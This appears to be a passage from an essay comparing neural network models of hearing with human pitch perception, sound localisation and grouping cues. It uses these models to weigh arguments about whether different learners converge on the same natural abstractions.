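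Many researchers had attributed the importance of low partials in pitch perception to the cochlea, whose filters separate low partials but not high ones. To test this, Saddler and colleagues kept the simulated ear fixed and changed the training sounds. Speech and music have most of their energy at low frequencies, and training on synthetic tones with the same average spectrum, and the same variation around it, was enough to produce human-like networks. When the researchers inverted the average spectrum to make high frequencies strongest, the networks became good at tones with only high partials and poor at tones with low ones. Their thresholds correlated with human thresholds at −0.98. A network with a simulated human ear can therefore learn the opposite of human pitch perception if its training sounds differ enough from speech and music.

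Background noise during training mattered too. Like people, networks trained in heavy noise could work out F0 when the component at that frequency was missing. They distinguished F0s less than 1% apart with up to four of the lowest partials missing. Networks trained with little or no noise got sharply worse once the first two partials were missing. A network can rely on the lowest partials alone in clean recordings because they are always audible. Noise can mask any partial, so the network has to learn that the others indicate the same F0. The clean and noisy recordings contained the same redundancy, the property that makes F0 a natural latent, but the networks learned to use it only when noise made the lowest partials unreliable.

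Changing the timing of nerve firing in the simulated ear affected the networks more than changing the width of its cochlear filters. Halving or doubling the filters' width, or giving them all the same width, made little difference. Auditory nerve fibres fire in step with a sound wave up to about 3,000 Hz, which preserves the wave's fine timing. Lowering this limit to 1,000 Hz or less made the networks worse at discriminating F0. With the lower limit, their discrimination also got worse as tones got louder, unlike people's. Raising the limit to 6,000 or 9,000 Hz brought no clear benefit.

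In another version, the networks received the raw waveform and learned their own filters. They made little use of high partials and were less human-like in two of the five experiments. Learning to estimate F0 therefore didn't lead them to learn cochlea-like filters. Saddler and colleagues suggest that the cochlea reflects many auditory tasks, not just pitch perception.

*Questions and controversies surrounding the perception and neural coding of pitch*, a review, connects these results with an earlier proposal that the statistics of periodic sounds, such as voiced speech, explain many features of human pitch perception. The networks support that proposal and show what leads a learner that needs F0 to extract it as people do. They can't show that a learner would discover F0 without being trained to, because F0 was the label they had to produce. In the last stage of the best networks, units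 responded to a particular F0 whichever partials carried it, and this tuning disappeared when the researchers jittered the partials.

### Localisation without echoes, noise or natural sounds

Francl and McDermott (2020), in *Deep neural network models of sound localization reveal how perception is adapted*, changed the training environment more directly. They first trained networks to identify the direction of everyday sounds in virtual rooms with echoes and background noise, and simulated how a mannequin's head and ears would filter each sound. These networks located sounds in a real conference room about as well as people do in comparable tests, and they reproduced human results from a range of classic experiments. They then trained new networks in three altered environments: one without echoes, one without background noise, and one with narrow bands of noise in place of natural sounds.

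Networks trained without echoes did not show the precedence effect, in which two clicks a few milliseconds apart both seem to come from the location of the first. Without echoes, giving more weight to the first sound to arrive does not help a network locate the source. These networks also differed from people in how much they relied on differences in arrival time between the ears.

People also locate a sound more accurately when it covers a wider range of frequencies. Removing background noise from training mainly affected this trait, and of all the networks, those trained without noise matched it least well.

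The networks trained on narrow bands of noise differed most from people in the test that used unfamiliar ears. The outer ear filters a sound differently depending on the height of its source, and people become poor at judging that height when they wear moulds that reshape their ears. A narrow band of noise contains too few frequencies to reveal this filtering, so these networks presumably never learned to use it.

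Networks trained in each of the three altered worlds did worse in the real conference room. The human traits are therefore useful in ordinary surroundings, and whether a network acquires them depends on its training. According to McGovern Institute's *Where did that sound come from* (2022), the researchers think the results support the idea that human localisation is adapted to the environments in which people evolved. However, the experiments can't separate evolution from childhood learning, because a single training process stands in for both.

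### Precise timing in three tasks

Saddler and McDermott varied the same limit on nerve timing in networks that located sounds, recognised voices or recognised words, all in noise. Reducing the limit from 3,000 to 50 Hz increased the average localisation error by 6.4 degrees and lowered voice recognition by 10.5 percentage points, but lowered word recognition by only 2.1. For localisation, nearly all the increase in error came from lowering the limit below 1,000 Hz, and the networks with a 1,000 Hz limit were the most human-like. For voices and words, most of the improvement came from raising the limit from 50 to 320 Hz, a range that includes the F0 of most speech.

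People find a familiar voice harder to recognise when an experimenter raises or lowers its F0, or makes it inharmonic. Networks with precise timing had the same weakness. Networks whose timing was limited to 50 Hz handled the altered voices better than people do, apparently because they had learned to recognise voices without using pitch. The low limit removed timing but barely changed the pattern of activity along the simulated cochlea, so some information about F0 must still have been available. Evidently, networks may not learn to use pitch as people do if the information about it is in a form that is hard to use.

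The task also mattered within a single network. Each network learned to recognise both words and voices, and shared all but its final stage between the two tasks. Without competing sounds, changing F0 or removing harmonicity did not affect word recognition in people or networks. A learner can therefore depend on pitch to recognise voices while hardly using it to recognise words.

The networks gave priority to the first arrival of a sound (the precedence effect) at every timing limit. Those without precise timing apparently did so by comparing loudness at the two ears when the sound began. This is a good example of different sensors leading to the same strategy, since echoes pose a problem for any listener.

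Networks with the full 3,000 Hz limit exceeded human ability in one respect. They could detect timing differences of about 20 microseconds between the ears at frequencies up to 2,500 Hz, whereas people lose this ability entirely by about 1,500 Hz. In the brain, signals from each ear pass through several connections before they are combined, and each connection blurs their timing. When Saddler and McDermott kept the two ears' signals separate through a network's first stages, the network lost its superhuman sensitivity but located natural sounds in noise no less accurately. The original network had learned a distinction that its task didn't require, presumably because learning it had no drawback.

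### Which pressures must learners share?

These experiments bear on a disagreement about how much two learners must have in common to converge. In *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth expects a wide range of cognitive architectures to learn approximately the same concepts. A commenter on a later post, *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, defends the strong form of this claim, saying that learners need to share only the nearly universal pressures to predict well and to use time and space efficiently. If convergence required more than that, the hypothesis would lose the strength that makes it interesting.

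*Abstractions are not Natural* offers a small example against this view, in which economy makes a program use abstractions but its goal determines which ones. The program moves around a grid of 36 black or white pixels and can flip each one. It scores points for making the top half black and the bottom half white. With unlimited memory, it can store a separate rule for every pixel. If it has to be short, it will probably use the categories "top half" and "bottom half". If the points were for a white rim and a black centre, an equally short program would use "rim" and "centre" instead, although the grid is the same.

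A reply to the essay accepts that narrow learners may differ in this way, but argues that a learner with general-purpose abilities will need almost all the natural abstractions in its surroundings. It adds that the more two learners' senses differ, the more capable they must be before they converge. On this view, a network that only estimates F0 or names words is a weak test of the hypothesis, and its failures don't refute it. That is reasonable, but it means that almost no experiment on hearing so far could refute the hypothesis, and that these networks' successes should also count for less as evidence.

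*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* makes convergence conditional on learners having similar data, pressures and goals, and a limited range of solutions. Its main example is an image classifier that recognises apples correctly until an almost imperceptible change to the picture makes it report a toaster. Researchers made a classifier's categories much more human-like by requiring consistent answers across several resolutions of the same image. Fooling the new classifier required changes that people could understand, such as giving a cloud a dark outline to turn it into a mountain. In this case, the human-like categories depended on an extra requirement, and tests on ordinary pictures had not revealed how the original categories differed from human ones.

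The post discusses the risk that arises when a system acts on its concepts under strong optimisation. Two concepts can agree on every familiar case but differ on others, and a search for those differences can find them. In hearing, researchers find such cases by searching for model metamers.

In the discussion of *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, another commenter objects that the distinction may be empty. Wings evolved several times because physical laws limit how anything can fly, so the commenter treats the convergence and the laws as parts of the same phenomenon. This seems right for the precedence effect. Echoes exist in the world, and every network trained with them learned to favour the first arrival, whatever its timing limit. The two views predict different results when the learner changes but the world does not. Wider cochlear filters left pitch perception largely intact, which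 fits Wentworth's view, but poorer timing affected it, which fits the conditional view better.

A more sceptical position is that what counts as natural depends on the observer's scale and instruments. Training data never sample the world neutrally, because people choose what to record and build the equipment. A voice with an F0 of 100 Hz repeats every 10 milliseconds, so a learner that heard only isolated 5-millisecond stretches would never observe a complete cycle. One that averaged sound over an hour could not tell individual talkers apart. F0 is a good summary for learners that attend to sound over hundredths of a second to a few seconds. This restricts the hypothesis, but the choice of summary isn't arbitrary, because all such learners face the same regularity.

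Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins put more weight on the task. They argue that a harder task leaves fewer workable solutions, so the systems that succeed tend to resemble one another. Suppose 10,000 strategies can recognise words in quiet. If one in ten also copes with noise, one in ten with echoes and one in ten with unfamiliar talkers, and these abilities are independent, only ten strategies cope with all three. The link between accuracy and human-like behaviour in the pitch networks fits this argument. In *From sound to source*, Alavilli and McDermott (2026) report further evidence from networks trained to recognise everyday sounds in scenes with several sources. Those trained on larger datasets agreed more closely with both human behaviour and brain responses.

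Difficulty alone can't be enough for convergence. Some separation networks do the hard job of recovering two clean voices very precisely, yet fail when the partials are shifted by 3% of F0. A task that demands precision rules out crude strategies but can still be solved by brittle ones. The task has to be hard in the ways that have shaped human hearing, which appear to include noise and echoes.

### Five conditions and four cues

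The experiments and arguments suggest five conditions under which a network should come to use a grouping cue as people do:

- The regularity is strong in the training sounds. The precedence effect disappeared when the training world had no echoes.
- The task needs it. Networks depended on pitch more for recognising voices than for recognising words.
- The sensor preserves it in a usable form. Networks with poor timing stopped depending on a voice's pitch.
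- No easier shortcut does the same job. In clean recordings, the lowest partials gave away F0, so networks didn't learn to manage without them.
- The architecture can express it. A network that analyses each short slice of sound separately can't learn that one component started early.

The last condition may matter least among reasonably deep networks. Very shallow pitch networks performed poorly and were less human-like, but *A deep learning framework for understanding cochlear implants* reports that different deep architectures gave similar results given the same task and kind of input.

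Only the first condition concerns the sounds alone. The others depend at least partly on the learner, and some are easier to meet than others. Many learners will have to deal with noise, for example, but few will have nerve fibres that follow a wave up to 3,000 Hz.

The table applies the conditions to the four grouping cues. Most of the findings on separation come from the networks of Parikh's and Li's groups, and those on recognition from Griffith's group. "Untested" means none of the works cited here made the comparison.

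| Cue | Prediction | Finding in separation networks | Finding in recognition networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonicity | Networks should use it, because it is strong in voices and instruments. Clean training may make them depend on a complete series. | They use it, and depend on it far more than people do. | Inharmonic voices cause a modest loss, as in people. The mistuning at which one partial separates is **untested**. |
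| Onset synchrony | Networks should use it, because it is strong in most sounds and easy to detect. They may neglect it if harmonicity already does the job. | A broadly trained network uses it, but harmonicity can override it, unlike in people. | **Untested** |
| Common change in loudness | Use should vary with the training sounds, since the cue is strong in applause and weak in running water. | A broadly trained network separated tones better when one wavered in loudness. The effect of different training sounds is **untested**. | **Untested** |
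| Common change in frequency | Networks trained on natural sounds should mostly ignore it, because F0 already captures the movement. | Wavering helped one network, but changes in F0 could explain this. The test with inharmonic tones is **untested**. | **Untested** |

The harmonicity row is weaker support for the conditions than it looks, because a network's dependence on complete harmonic series is easy to explain after seeing it. The support is slightly stronger because the conditions come from work on pitch and localisation rather than grouping, but a real test would need results for the table's empty cells.

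The recognition column has the most gaps and is also the more informative one, because training rewards those networks only for identifying the right word, not for separating sources. Darwin and Sutherland's vowels would work well for testing onset, since a recognition network could classify each vowel directly.

### Why separation networks depend so heavily on harmonicity

The conditions predict that separation networks will use harmonicity, but not that they will fail when it is slightly disturbed. The pitch experiments suggest a reason. Parikh and colleagues' Conv-TasNet failed on tones missing the first two partials (F0 and the next one up), and networks that Saddler and colleagues trained with little or no noise got much worse once the same two were missing. Both had learned from recordings in which the low partials were nearly always present and audible. Conv-TasNet's recordings did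 include a second voice, but a voice hides only some frequencies at a time, while broadband noise can hide a whole region.

Conv-TasNet also learned its own filters from the waveform, and the pitch networks became less human-like when they did the same. The training sounds, the lack of noise and the learned filters could therefore all have led Conv-TasNet to the same narrow strategy.

Its training score may have contributed by rewarding precision. With an F0 of 100 Hz and a jitter of 3%, a partial slips by up to 3% of a cycle from its harmonic position over one 10-millisecond period. Over 100 milliseconds, it can slip by up to 30% of a cycle, enough to change the waveform considerably. A small jitter would therefore destroy the pattern for a network that relies on exact repetition over many periods. People also become more sensitive to mistuning in longer tones, but they can't depend on exact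 repetition because they have to cope with voices that are breathy, whispered or partly hidden.

Researchers could easily separate these explanations by retraining Conv-TasNet with background noise, then with a fixed simulated cochlea, then with both, and repeating the 3% test each time. If noise alone made the network much more tolerant, its original training was too easy. If neither change helped, the score would be the most likely explanation. Existing results suggest that noise won't fully solve the problem. Two of the six networks that Cusimano and colleagues compared with listeners had been trained on speech in noise, and they still matched human illusions less well than the hand-built model, although that comparison didn't isolate harmonicity.

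Whether this counts against the natural abstractions hypothesis depends on the grade of convergence. Conv-TasNet and human hearing both rely on an important regularity, that one voice produces related partials, but the network applies it more narrowly, excluding tones with missing partials and voices with tiny irregularities. The conditional view predicts this pattern of agreement on ordinary voices and disagreement on sounds slightly different from them. A defender of the stronger view can answer that a more capable network, trained on more varied sounds, would apply the regularity more broadly. Li and colleagues' broadly trained network moved only part of the way toward this.

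### Why people neglect coherent frequency movement

Humans neglect coherent frequency movement, which is hard to explain because the cue is physically reliable and the ear preserves it. Of the five conditions, the one about shortcuts explains this best, since a listener who tracks F0 has little left to learn from the movement.

Researchers could measure how much is left. Let S be whether two partials share a source, H how well they fit a common F0, and M whether they move together. The extra value of movement is then

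I(S; M | H) = H₁ − H₂

where H₁ is the uncertainty about S for a listener who knows only how well the partials fit an F0, and H₂ is the uncertainty that remains once the listener also knows whether they move together. If the difference is close to zero in natural recordings, ignoring the movement costs almost nothing. Młynarski and McDermott's statistics of which features occur together would be a natural starting point for the estimate, which none of the works cited here reports.

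The difference is unlikely to be exactly zero, because pitch movement could help when noise makes F0 hard to estimate, or when one voice's rising pitch crosses another's falling pitch. If the difference were large, people would be missing a useful cue, and the explanation would have to lie in the ear, the brain or evolutionary history. Convergence between people and networks would then be less likely, because a network need not share those limits.

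Training experiments could also address this question. Griffith and colleagues' word-recognition networks are better candidates than Parikh and colleagues' separation networks, one trained on natural speech and one on inharmonic speech. The word-recognition networks still understand inharmonic speech fairly well, and its partials still rise and fall together, so disrupting that movement could lower their performance. The separation network trained on natural speech already fails almost completely on inharmonic voices, which leaves little room for a further drop.

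An experimenter could instead let each partial of the target voice move independently, keeping the size of the movements and the resonances of the speech as similar as possible. If the networks ignore coherent movement, this should do little further harm to their performance. The experimenter could then train the same architecture from the start on inharmonic speech, in which coherent movement is no longer redundant. If the network came to depend on coherent movement only after this second training, that would support the view that people neglect the cue because natural sounds make it unnecessary. The experimenter should also test human listeners on the same recordings, since the evidence that people neglect the cue comes mostly from simple tones and steady vowels.
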